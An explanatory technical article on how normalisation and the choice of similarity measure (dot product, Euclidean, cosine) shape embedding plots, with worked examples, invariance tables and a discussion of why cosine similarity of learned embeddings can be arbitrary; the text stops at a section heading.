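# Choosing a similarity measure and a normalisation before plotting embeddings

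## Embedding plots and the choices made before drawing them

An embedding is a vector of real numbers that a model assigns to a token, a sentence, an item or a feature. A language model first turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and then works on vectors until the last step. An embedding plot shows a selection of these vectors as points. How close two points lie depends on how the researcher rescaled the vectors and on which similarity measure was used, whether the researcher chose it or the software applied it by default. People tend to read nearby points as things the model treats alike, so these choices affect what they conclude from the plot.

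### The vectors, and why people plot them

Token embeddings come from a lookup table with one fixed vector per token. Hidden states are the vectors inside the network. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector for every position in the text, known in interpretability research as the residual stream. The layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the hidden state for "dog" differs from sentence to sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared each word's hidden states across contexts in three older models (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2). A single fixed vector per word explained on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states, after subtracting the share expected for a random assortment of words. Plots of token embeddings and hidden states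 can therefore look quite different for the same words.

A sentence embedding represents a whole passage as one vector. An unembedding vector represents a single token at the model's output. The model takes the dot product of each unembedding vector with its final hidden state to score that token as the next token.

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so (3, 4) has norm 5. Specialists in visualisation often use "embedding" to mean the two-dimensional picture itself, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) do throughout their review of plotting methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*.

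Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network arrives at its outputs, plot embeddings because they sometimes form recognisable shapes. Calendar months form a circle and historical years a smooth curve, both in simple word-embedding models and in large language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to the statistics of text. How often two months occur together, for example, depends only on the time between them. The same measures of closeness also have uses besides plotting. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) lists studies that use them to compare models with human similarity judgements and brain activity, track changes in word meaning, measure social bias and grade generated text.

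De Bodt and colleagues compare a plot to a microscope. It can show researchers something nobody thought to look for and help them form hypotheses, but they have to test those hypotheses with a separate analysis, normally on the full vectors.

### From vectors to a picture

The route has six steps: choose a sample, transform the vectors, choose a measure, compute distances or neighbourhoods, project or cluster, and draw.

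What an embedding plot shows depends partly on which hidden states are sampled and whether they are averaged first. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each, taken from books written before 1919. They often left out the first token of each passage because its hidden state has such a large norm that it can hide the structure among the others. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) plots mean hidden states, one for each value on an ordered scale, and notes that the means can fall neatly along a line even when the individual tokens behind them do not.

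Sometimes the choice is between two kinds of vector for the same inputs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares a plot of raw embeddings with a plot of sparse-autoencoder activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The second plot uses only how strongly each feature is active, without the features' directions in the original space. If a circle of months appears there too, it comes from the pattern of activity across inputs, not from correlated feature directions.

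Centring subtracts the same mean vector from every embedding. Unit-normalising divides each embedding by its own norm, so that each has length one. Standardisation centres the embeddings and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the sample. Whitening centres them and then applies a linear map that makes the sample covariance the identity matrix, so that every direction has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated.

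Normalisation can greatly change what an embedding plot shows. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, fed 85 short prompts, many of them contradictions or paradoxes, to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and plotted the hidden states at layer 12. The direction of greatest variance held 92.2% of the total variance, and a point's position along it correlated with the point's norm at 0.99995, so the main axis in effect measured vector length. After Lee unit-normalised the vectors, the leading direction held 26.1%. Eighty-five prompts on one model cannot show how common this is, and normalisation sometimes makes less difference. Ning and colleagues found that plots of GPT-2's hidden states by position in the text looked nearly identical with and without unit-normalisation. They also found that the outputs of attention components (which move information between positions) and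 of MLPs (which process each position separately) occupied distinct regions either way. Drawing both versions takes very little work, and a pattern that appears in both is easier to believe.

The researcher then chooses a measure. The usual candidates are Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance; cosine similarity, which compares only directions; and coordinate-rank similarity, which is the Spearman correlation between two vectors' coordinates and so uses their order but not their size. Most plotting methods default to Euclidean distance, according to de Bodt and colleagues. Ning and colleagues switched to cosine distance for some of their plots, on the grounds that models seem to represent concepts as directions. That is reasonable, but cosine similarity discards a vector's overall size, and by their own account of the hypothesis, a vector's extent along a direction indicates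 how strongly the concept is present.

Once a measure has been chosen, the computer can calculate the distance between each pair of points. Six points make 15 pairs, and half a million points make about 125 billion, which is one reason many methods keep only neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood of a point is the set of the k points closest to it under a stated measure, so it is undefined until someone has picked a measure. The value of k is often between 5 and 50.

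Projection discards most of what is left. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each a vector of 768 numbers, and the two directions of greatest variance together held 6.6% of the variance. What is lost depends on the method. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) plots tokens by a set of measurements made on each. One method showed the spacing tokens as a separate fin on the edge of the cloud, while a projection onto the three directions of greatest variance placed them in the middle.

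Plotting software often stretches one axis to fill the page, which distorts the apparent distances between points, so de Bodt and colleagues recommend fixing the aspect ratio at one to one.

### What each method takes as input

Principal component analysis (PCA) normally centres the vectors, then projects them onto the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. It has Euclidean geometry built in, so the user doesn't choose a measure. Classical multidimensional scaling, which starts from pairwise distances instead of vectors, gives the same picture as PCA when those distances are Euclidean.

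t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, takes the Euclidean distances between points in its standard form and converts them into probabilities that stand for similarity. It then arranges points on the page so that close neighbours stay close, with no promise about the distances between far-apart groups.

UMAP uses a distance measure that the user chooses. As *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) describes, it builds a weighted graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. It then looks for a two-dimensional layout whose graph differs as little as possible from the original graph.

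A similarity heatmap shows the similarity between each pair of embeddings as a coloured cell in a square grid, so it needs no projection. It does need an order for the rows and columns, and blocks that are easy to see in one order can be hard to see in another.

Drawing a dendrogram requires a table of pairwise distances and a rule for the distance between two groups, such as the average over all cross-group pairs. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one tree remains, and the height of each join is the distance between the two merged groups.

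Several of these methods can start from a table of distances instead of vectors. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) runs UMAP this way, tries neighbourhood sizes from 3 to 12, and keeps the size that scores best on "trustworthiness", a standard check of whether neighbours in the picture were neighbours in the original table. The check is worth doing, but it treats the distances in the table as correct, so a picture can score very well even if the measure used to compute them was poorly chosen.

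### Anisotropy

Embeddings seldom spread evenly over all directions, and the name for the unevenness is anisotropy. Ethayarajh measured it by taking random pairs of words and averaging their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the notation of Timkey and van Schijndel, for n random pairs of embeddings (x, y),

anisotropy ≈ (1/n) · Σ cos(x, y).

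In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random pairs of words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. This average affects how one should read a plot. A cosine similarity of 0.95 means that two embeddings are very similar if random pairs average 0, but less similar than a typical random pair if they average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average before interpreting any similarity.

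Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue in *IsoScore* that this average cosine between random pairs does not measure anisotropy. They define a cloud of points as isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity, meaning that it varies equally in every direction around its own centre. Moving the whole cloud changes the average cosine but not the covariance. A perfectly round cloud gives an average near 1 when it is far from the origin and near 0 when it is centred there. This matters in practice because the coordinates of the mean vector of GPT-2's embeddings ranged from −32.36 to 198.19 in their data. Rudman and colleagues seem right about the shape of the cloud, but the random-pair average is still useful for the narrower purpose of estimating what cosine similarity to expect by chance.

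### Invariance

That dispute depends on whether moving the whole cloud counts as a change. The choice of measure determines the answer to this and several similar questions. A measure m is invariant to a transformation T if applying T to both vectors leaves the measure's value unchanged, so that m(Tx, Ty) = m(x, y) for all vectors x and y. For a plot, it is often enough that the order of the distances stays the same, because every point then keeps the same nearest neighbours.

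Four transformations matter most for plots. A shift adds the same vector to every embedding. A rotation turns all the embeddings about the origin. Common scaling multiplies every coordinate by the same positive number, and separate scaling multiplies each coordinate by its own positive number, as when someone records one column of a dataset in millimetres and the others in metres. In the table, "same" means that neighbourhoods cannot change, and "may change" means that they can. The entries for centring, standardisation and whitening apply when the researcher recomputes the mean, standard deviations or covariance after the transformation.

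| Measure | Shift | Rotation | Common scaling | Separate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | may change | same | same | may change |
| Euclidean distance | same | same | same | may change |
| Cosine similarity | may change | same | same | may change |
| Cosine similarity after centring | same | same | same | may change |
| Euclidean distance after standardisation | same | may change | same | same |
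| Euclidean distance after whitening | same | same | same | same |
| Coordinate-rank similarity | may change | may change | same | may change |

The plain Euclidean and cosine rows follow from the catalogue of transformations in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey about comparing whole networks; the other rows follow from the definitions. Dot product and cosine similarity have identical entries, but they respond differently when each vector is scaled by its own positive factor. This scaling doesn't change cosine similarity or coordinate-rank similarity, but it can reorder the neighbours under every other measure in the table. The table also shows which invariances a transformation adds. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, for the comparison of models, that preprocessing adds invariances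 a measure lacks, and that centring adds invariance to shifts.

A measure that is invariant to a change cannot detect it, so the choice depends on which changes carry no information. Having the most "same" entries is therefore not a good reason to pick a row. One argument is that if a linear layer follows, it can undo any invertible linear map of its input, so perhaps no such map should count as a difference. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied maps of this kind to small trained networks and adjusted the next layer to compensate. Many nearest neighbours changed, while the predictions stayed the same.

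*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), however, argues that a measure for comparing networks should be invariant to rotation and to scaling all coordinates by the same factor, but not to every invertible linear map. Klabunde and colleagues summarise the reasons: training is not invariant to invertible linear maps, and a measure that is invariant to all of them treats all full-rank sets of embeddings as equivalent once the vectors have more coordinates than there are examples.

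### Six points in the plane

Six points are enough to show these differences at work:

| Point | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | (10, 2) | (11, 2) | (15, 3) | (10, 5) | (6, −5) | (8, −7) |

Their mean is (10, 0), so the cloud sits well away from the origin, as clouds of real embeddings often do. The points have only two coordinates, so plotting them requires no projection, and any disagreement about which points are close together comes only from the measure and the transformation. A's nearest neighbour, for example, depends on the measure.

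## Dot product, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

In the six-point example, A's nearest neighbour is B by Euclidean distance and C by cosine similarity. B lies 1 unit from A. C lies about 5 units away, but its coordinates are exactly 1.5 times A's, so the two vectors point the same way. For two vectors x and y with n coordinates each, the three measures are:

- dot product: x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ
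- Euclidean distance: ‖x − y‖ = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)
- cosine similarity: cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The double bars stand for the norm. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. A high dot product or cosine similarity means two vectors are close, as does a low Euclidean distance.

| Compared with A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
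| Dot product | 114 | 156 | 110 | 50 | 66 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.00 | 5.10 | 3.00 | 8.06 | 9.22 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9998 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.628 | 0.609 |

C also ranks first by dot product, but mostly because it is the longest vector. It has the highest dot product with four of the other five points. A's dot product with itself is only 104, so by this measure B, C and D are all closer to A than A itself is, which makes the dot product an odd measure for a plot. It still matters because models compute it, for instance when they score the next token, and because it connects Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

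### The identity that links them

Each term in the squared Euclidean distance expands to (xᵢ − yᵢ)² = xᵢ² + yᵢ² − 2xᵢyᵢ. Adding up over all the coordinates gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 (x · y).

For A and C this is 104 + 234 − 2 × 156 = 26, and the square root of 26 is 5.10. Replacing the dot product with ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos(x, y) and rearranging splits the squared distance into two parts:

‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ (1 − cos(x, y)).

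The first part comes from the difference in length and the second from the difference in direction. Between A and C the second part is zero. A and B differ in direction by about one degree, but length still accounts for 0.965 of their squared distance of 1. The norms also multiply the second part, so the same angle puts two long vectors further apart than two short ones. A Euclidean plot therefore tends to spread out the long vectors and bunch the short ones together.

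### Unit-normalised vectors

If both vectors have length one, the difference in length disappears and the identity becomes ‖x − y‖² = 2 (1 − cos(x, y)). Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so for unit-normalised vectors it is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives this, and Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, spells out the consequence for neighbourhoods. Squaring and halving don't change the order of distances, so every point has the same k nearest neighbours under both measures. (Bouhsine was replying to the argument that rescaling can make cosine similarities arbitrary, which is the subject of the next section.)

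Software that offers only Euclidean distance will produce the same neighbourhoods as cosine similarity if the user unit-normalises the vectors first. In the example, A and C then both become (0.981, 0.196). The norms don't have to be one, as long as they are all equal. The less they vary, the less it matters which of the two measures the researcher picks, so it makes sense to check the norms before choosing.

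Euclidean and cosine distance can produce different plots even when they give identical neighbourhoods. For unit-normalised vectors, doubling the Euclidean distance quadruples the cosine distance. A dendrogram that merges groups by their average distance depends on the sizes of the distances as well as their order, so it may join the same groups in a different sequence under each measure.

### The triangle inequality

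Cosine distance breaks the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which most people expect a distance to obey. The inequality means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The cosine distance from E to D is 0.599, but the distances from E to A (0.372) and from A to D (0.035) add up to only 0.407. The angles do satisfy the inequality, since the 51.1 degrees from E to A and the 15.3 degrees from A to D add up to 66.4 degrees, exactly the angle from E to D.

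Cosine distance can violate the triangle inequality. For a small angle θ in radians, it is about θ²/2, so two small steps add up to less than one step across the same total angle. Squared Euclidean distance fails in the same way. Schubert shows this with the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, where the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4 but the two steps add up to only 2. The angle itself and the Euclidean distance between the unit-normalised vectors both satisfy the inequality.

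Some search software uses the triangle inequality to skip comparisons, and Schubert warns that it can miss neighbours if the measure breaks the inequality. The blog post *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality* suggests that the violation might suit word meanings. For example, a lion is like a king as a symbol and like a house cat as an animal, but a king is not much like a house cat. However, the angle obeys the inequality and puts neighbours in exactly the same order as cosine distance, so cosine distance doesn't find any neighbours that the angle would miss.

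### What the length of a vector holds

Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish A from C, even though C is 1.5 times as long. Whether this is a loss depends on what made C longer. If the coordinates were word counts, repeating a document several times would lengthen its vector without adding much information, as Schubert notes, so ignoring length would be sensible. But *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) points out that discarding length may be undesirable when it carries information such as confidence or the strength of an expression. Usually nobody chooses in advance what the length of a learned embedding should represent, so researchers have to measure what it represents.

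The clearest result concerns an older kind of word embedding. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, trained skip-gram embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word and learn it by predicting the words around it. Their corpus had 17 million tokens. For each word w they calculated how much the words near w differ from the corpus as a whole:

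KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log( p(w′|w) / p(w′) ).

Here p(w′) is how often the word w′ occurs in the corpus, p(w′|w) is how often it occurs among the words near w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The score is near zero for "the" and "of", which can appear anywhere, and high for "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings. The squared norm rose almost linearly with this score. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a linear fit accounted for 83% of the variance.

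A word's norm reflects how informative the word is, but also partly how rare it is. If a word occurs only ten times, the words around it will look unusual partly by chance, which inflates both its informativeness score and its norm. Oyama and colleagues estimated this bias and subtracted it. The correction raised the probability that a randomly chosen proper noun had a larger squared norm than a randomly chosen verb from 66% to 84%.

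The relationship also held, but only approximately, in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2. The tests on these models used the squared distance from a reference hidden state instead of the raw norm. The reference was the hidden state whose word predictions were closest to the overall word frequencies. A hidden state's distance from the origin may therefore mean something else.

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports that in BERT, a 2018 model, the more common a word was in the training text, the lower the cosine similarity between two uses of it, even when the meaning was the same. The study used 5,423 pairs of short texts that share a word, each labelled by experts according to whether the word has the same meaning in both. Zhou and colleagues represented each use by averaging the word's hidden states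 over BERT's last four layers. They then classed a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.8, a threshold they had tuned on the labels. Among the tenth of pairs with the most common words, they classed 25% as having the same meaning, while the human judges put the figure at 54%.

A second dataset had human ratings from 1 to 10 and included pairs of different words. Frequent words again had lower cosine similarities than expected from their ratings. Adding word frequency to a linear model that predicted the ratings from cosine similarity raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. A simple correction for frequency therefore won't fix the problem.

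To look for the cause, Zhou and colleagues took ten uses of each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere that contained all ten hidden states. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of word frequency. The result held for other measures, including the average norm. Frequent words in BERT thus tend to have longer and more scattered hidden states, whereas in skip-gram rare words tend to have longer vectors. A researcher therefore can't assume that length means the same thing in different models.

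Switching to Euclidean distance would probably leave much of this problem in place. The radius is itself a Euclidean measurement, and it implies that different uses of a frequent word also tend to lie further apart by Euclidean distance.

Norms in current models have been studied less, and the evidence is mixed. *Magnitude Matters* (2025) notes that a sentence embedding's norm can depend on sentence length or word frequency, which are weak indicators of the sentence's importance, but may also reflect how specific the sentence is. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) directly tested how useful norms are in retrievers, models that match a query to relevant documents. A query's norm multiplies all its dot products by the same amount, so only the documents' norms can change the ranking for that query.

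Contriever, an older retriever based on BERT, was trained with a score that kept the documents' lengths. Its ranking quality, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 33.4 when document length counted and 27.3 after a switch to cosine similarity, so length clearly helped. The results for Qwen3-0.6B, a small and more recent language model, were the opposite. After training on 503,000 examples, its best version on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests, ranked documents by direction alone and scored 45.3, while the version that used the plain dot product scored 13.4.

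Feng and Watanabe conclude that cosine similarity suits tasks where the two items are interchangeable, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also conclude that vector length can help when the items have different roles, like a query and a document. A plot usually treats its points as interchangeable, which favours cosine similarity. This evidence is indirect, though, because they trained a separate model for each measure, while someone drawing a plot has to take the vectors as they are.

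Colouring each point by its norm is an easy way to check whether length matters in a plot. It would have exposed the problem in Lee's plot of Gemma's hidden states, where the main axis was almost entirely vector length.

### Distance concentration

With hundreds or thousands of coordinates, the distances between random points become nearly equal, which researchers call distance concentration. A squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the terms are independent and similar in size, going from one coordinate to n multiplies the average of the sum by n but its typical fluctuation only by √n, so the differences between distances shrink relative to the average.

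*Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes for Exact Similarity Search in High Dimensions* (2008) gives an example with 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The average distance between two points is 2.87, and the median distance from a random location to its nearest point is 1.97, so the nearest point is about 69% as far away as an average one. With 10,000 random points in a square, that ratio would be about 1%.

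Cosine similarity also concentrates in high dimensions. In n dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors centred on the origin averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so the vectors are nearly at right angles when n is large. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance lose contrast as n grows. Schubert calls it a myth that cosine similarity works better than Euclidean distance in high dimensions, since cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance after unit-normalising.

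### The case for Euclidean distance

Tessari, Yao and Hogan (2024), in *Surpassing Cosine Similarity for Multidimensional Comparisons*, make the opposite claim. They generated pairs of random vectors with 2 to about 100 coordinates. As the number of coordinates grew, the cosine similarities bunched ever more tightly, around 0 when the coordinates could be positive or negative and around 0.75 when they were all positive. The Euclidean distances grew on average, but their spread stayed about the same. Tessari and colleagues took this as an advantage and built a new measure on it, the Dimension Insensitive Euclidean Metric (DIEM):

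DIEM = ((v_max − v_min) / σ²) × (‖x − y‖ − E[d]).

Here v_max and v_min are the largest and smallest values a coordinate can take, E[d] is the expected distance between two random vectors, and σ² is the variance of that distance. The average score for two random vectors is 0, regardless of the number of coordinates. Lower scores mean greater similarity.

The spread of the distances stays constant as the dimension increases, but their average grows, so the distances still concentrate relative to their size. For random coordinates between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the distance is about 17% of the average with 12 coordinates and about 3% with 384. The cosine similarity of 0.75 arises because the cloud is off-centre, not really because of the dimension. The product of two independent coordinates averages 1/4 and the square of one averages 1/3, and the ratio of these is 0.75. Subtracting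 the mean would bring the similarity back to 0.

More importantly for plots, DIEM keeps every point's nearest neighbours the same. Within one set of embeddings, v_max, v_min, σ² and E[d] are constants, so DIEM sorts pairs in the same order as plain Euclidean distance. It could only help to compare scores between spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

Tessari and colleagues also tried DIEM on MiniLM, a sentence-embedding model with 384 coordinates. They compared 8,628 pairs of sentences from a similarity benchmark, then all 74 million possible pairings. The most common cosine similarity fell from about 0.8 to 0, while the most common DIEM score moved from about −120 to −100. They consider the 0 a weakness because random vectors would give the same value. However, nearly all of the 74 million pairings are of unrelated sentences, so 0 seems a reasonable answer, and it is far from the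 0.8 for the benchmark pairs.

The DIEM paper also cites as an advantage that the MiniLM vectors' score of −100 differs significantly from the random baseline of 0. This difference seems to come mostly from the lengths of the vectors. The formula puts random pairs about 8 times the coordinate range apart, while a score of −100 corresponds to a distance of only about 2 times the range. The MiniLM vectors are much shorter than the random ones, but that doesn't show whether the sentences have similar meanings. The benchmark includes human similarity ratings, and checking each measure against them would have been a better test than comparing histograms.

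The paper that introduced DIEM describes it as unsuitable for unit-length vectors, which rules it out for the many sentence-embedding models that produce them. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) reports that DIEM's formula for the expected distance fits the weights of language models badly, because these often have long-tailed and sparse distributions. The argument from dimension therefore gives little reason to prefer Euclidean distance. A better reason to use it is that vector length is meaningful in the data.

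### Why learned embeddings concentrate less

Distances concentrate severely when coordinates vary independently, but the coordinates of learned embeddings usually don't. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) explains that data with many coordinates can lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and that this lower number, the intrinsic dimension, is a better guide to how much distances concentrate. *dX-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) notes that nearest neighbours stay meaningful if most dimensions carry relevant information, and argues that word embeddings seem to meet this condition because training places similar words close together.

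The MiniLM results fit this. Among 10,000 random directions in 384 dimensions, the best match for a given vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, but the paired sentences most often scored about 0.8.

Concentration can still affect which of a point's neighbours is closest. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) cites a definition that calls a nearest-neighbour search unstable for a given ε if most points are less than (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest one. Within a tight cluster, all the points may be about equally far from a given point, so it matters little which is nearest. Classifiers that rely on a point's k nearest neighbours still work well in high dimensions, which suggests that the cluster a point belongs to is more reliable than its single closest neighbour, including when reading a plot.

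A researcher can measure the problem before plotting by computing the relative contrast, the average distance divided by the distance to the nearest neighbour, as in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012). This ratio is about 1.46 for the random points in the 50-dimensional cube. It rises as the dataset grows, though very slowly in high dimensions, and is usually higher for vectors with many zeros, which would include sparse-autoencoder activations. If it is close to 1 for a set of embeddings, small changes to the vectors can reorder the neighbours under either Euclidean distance or cosine similarity.

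## The argument that cosine similarity of learned embeddings can be arbitrary

Choosing between similarity measures makes sense only if training determines the vectors. In some models, many different sets of vectors can make exactly the same predictions, yet two items may have a high cosine similarity in one set and a negative one in another. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, made this argument for recommender systems, which predict what a person will watch or buy. They studied linear models because these have exact solutions, so readers can check most of the argument algebraically.

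### The model and the premises

The model, a matrix factorisation, learns from a table X with one row per user and one column per item. An entry might be 1 if the user watched a film and 0 if not. The model learns two matrices, A and B, each with one row per item and k columns. Each row of B is an item's embedding. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has consumed, so the user embeddings are the rows of XA. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings, so XABᵀ holds all the predictions and should be close to X.

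Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large values (a regulariser), which discourages the model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

- product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Double bars around a matrix stand for the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In linear models the product penalty is equivalent to randomly dropping inputs during training. The separate penalties resemble weight decay, a standard way to keep a neural network's weights small.

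The argument applies to the product penalty:

1. The predictions depend only on dot products between user vectors and item vectors.
2. The whole training objective, penalty included, depends on A and B only through the product ABᵀ.
3. Multiplying each column of A by some non-zero number, and dividing the same column of B by that number, leaves ABᵀ unchanged. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, then (AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ.
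4. The rescaled vectors are therefore exactly as good a solution as the original ones.
5. The cosine similarity of two items generally changes with D.
6. Nothing in the data or the objective determines D.

If all six premises hold, the cosine similarity of two items depends partly on something other than the data. The second premise is the most open to challenge, because rescaling the columns changes the penalty in many models.

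Cosine similarities can be arbitrary without being random. Training software always returns one particular solution, and Bouhsine points out that the optimiser's own biases select a particular D. The cosines might be the same on every run, but they would still partly reflect how the software searches for a solution. A different program could return different cosines for a model that makes the same predictions.

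### A case small enough to check by hand

Take two items, P = (1, 1) and Q = (1, −1), and a user at (2, 1). The predicted scores are 3 for P and 1 for Q. Tripling one coordinate of both items, and dividing the user's matching coordinate by three, leaves both scores the same:

| Version | P | Q | User | Scores | Cosine of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
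| Items' first coordinate tripled | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Items' second coordinate tripled | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

Multiplying the items' first coordinate by t makes their cosine similarity (t² − 1)/(t² + 1), which can be any value between −1 and 1.

Rescaling can also change an item's nearest neighbour. Suppose a third item, R = (−1, 1), has a score of −1. In the original version, P is equally close to Q and R. Tripling the first coordinate makes Q the nearest neighbour of P, while tripling the second makes R the nearest. Plots of the two rescaled versions would therefore show different nearest neighbours for P, even though the model's predictions are the same.

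Switching to another measure wouldn't help. The Euclidean distance between P and Q is 2, 2 and 6 in the three versions, and it picks the same nearest neighbours for P as cosine similarity does. The dot product of P and Q is 0, 8 and −8. Steck and colleagues attribute the problem to the freedom in the embeddings rather than to cosine similarity. Only the dot products between a user and an item stay fixed, and a plot of items alone doesn't use them.

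In general, if D has the numbers d₁ to d_k on its diagonal, the cosine of items i and j becomes

cos(i, j) = Σₘ (bᵢₘ bⱼₘ / dₘ²) / √( Σₘ (bᵢₘ² / dₘ²) · Σₘ (bⱼₘ² / dₘ²) ),

where bᵢₘ is coordinate m of item i in the original solution. D affects both the dot product in the numerator and the norms in the denominator. For a user and an item it affects only the norms. The cosine between the user and P in the example is still 0.95, 0.79 or 0.47 depending on the version, even though their dot product is always 3.

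### The exact solution and the full-rank case

The exact solution uses the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular patterns across the items, each of length one, and the columns of U are the matching patterns across the users. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strong each pattern is in the data. Under the product penalty, the best solution with k columns is

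ABᵀ = V_k · diag( 1 / (1 + λ/σᵢ²) ) · V_kᵀ,

where V_k holds the first k columns of V. The penalty leaves strong patterns almost intact and shrinks weak ones towards zero.

This formula gives the product ABᵀ but not A and B separately. Steck and colleagues first split the diagonal matrix evenly between A and B, so that both equal V_k · diag(1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²))^½, but any other split fits equally well.

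The strangest result comes when k equals the number of items p, which they call the full-rank case. V is then a square matrix whose rows, like its columns, have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Put the whole diagonal matrix into A:

A = V · diag( 1 / (1 + λ/σᵢ²) ), B = V.

The item embeddings are now the rows of V, so their cosine similarities are the entries of VVᵀ, which is the identity matrix. Every item has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with every other item. Steck and colleagues call this "bizarre", since the model may still predict very well. A heatmap of these cosines would be blank except for its diagonal. Every pair of items would also be a Euclidean distance of √2 apart, so any clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot would come from the plotting method. P and Q in their original positions are a two-item example, apart from a common scale factor.

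In the same solution, every item embedding has length one, so ranking items by their cosine with a user gives the same order as ranking them by the model's predicted scores. Testing only how well the user-item cosines recommend items would therefore not reveal that the item-item cosines carry no information.

Putting the whole diagonal matrix into B instead makes A = V. The user embeddings are then XV, which is the raw data rotated, so the cosine between two users is the same as the cosine between their rows in X, and training has no effect on it. The cosines between different items are no longer all zero.

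### Any invertible matrix will do

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, had already made much the same argument about older word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe. These models learn one set of vectors for words and another for the contexts they occur in, and the training objective depends only on the product of the two. Any invertible matrix, not just one that rescales columns, can therefore transform the word vectors without changing the objective, as long as its inverse transforms the context vectors. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) relies on the same fact for a model that predicts how likely two words are to occur together.

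Among these transformations, rotations and scaling every coordinate by the same factor leave all cosines unchanged. Carrington and colleagues exclude these and count d(d + 1)/2 − 1 remaining degrees of freedom for embeddings with d coordinates. For the usual 300 coordinates, that is 45,149, compared with 299 for column rescaling alone.

This makes the full-rank case even worse. The item embeddings then form an invertible square matrix, and multiplying it by a suitable invertible matrix can produce any other invertible matrix of the same size. The item embeddings could therefore be any p linearly independent vectors, with whatever cosines those vectors have.

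### The simulation

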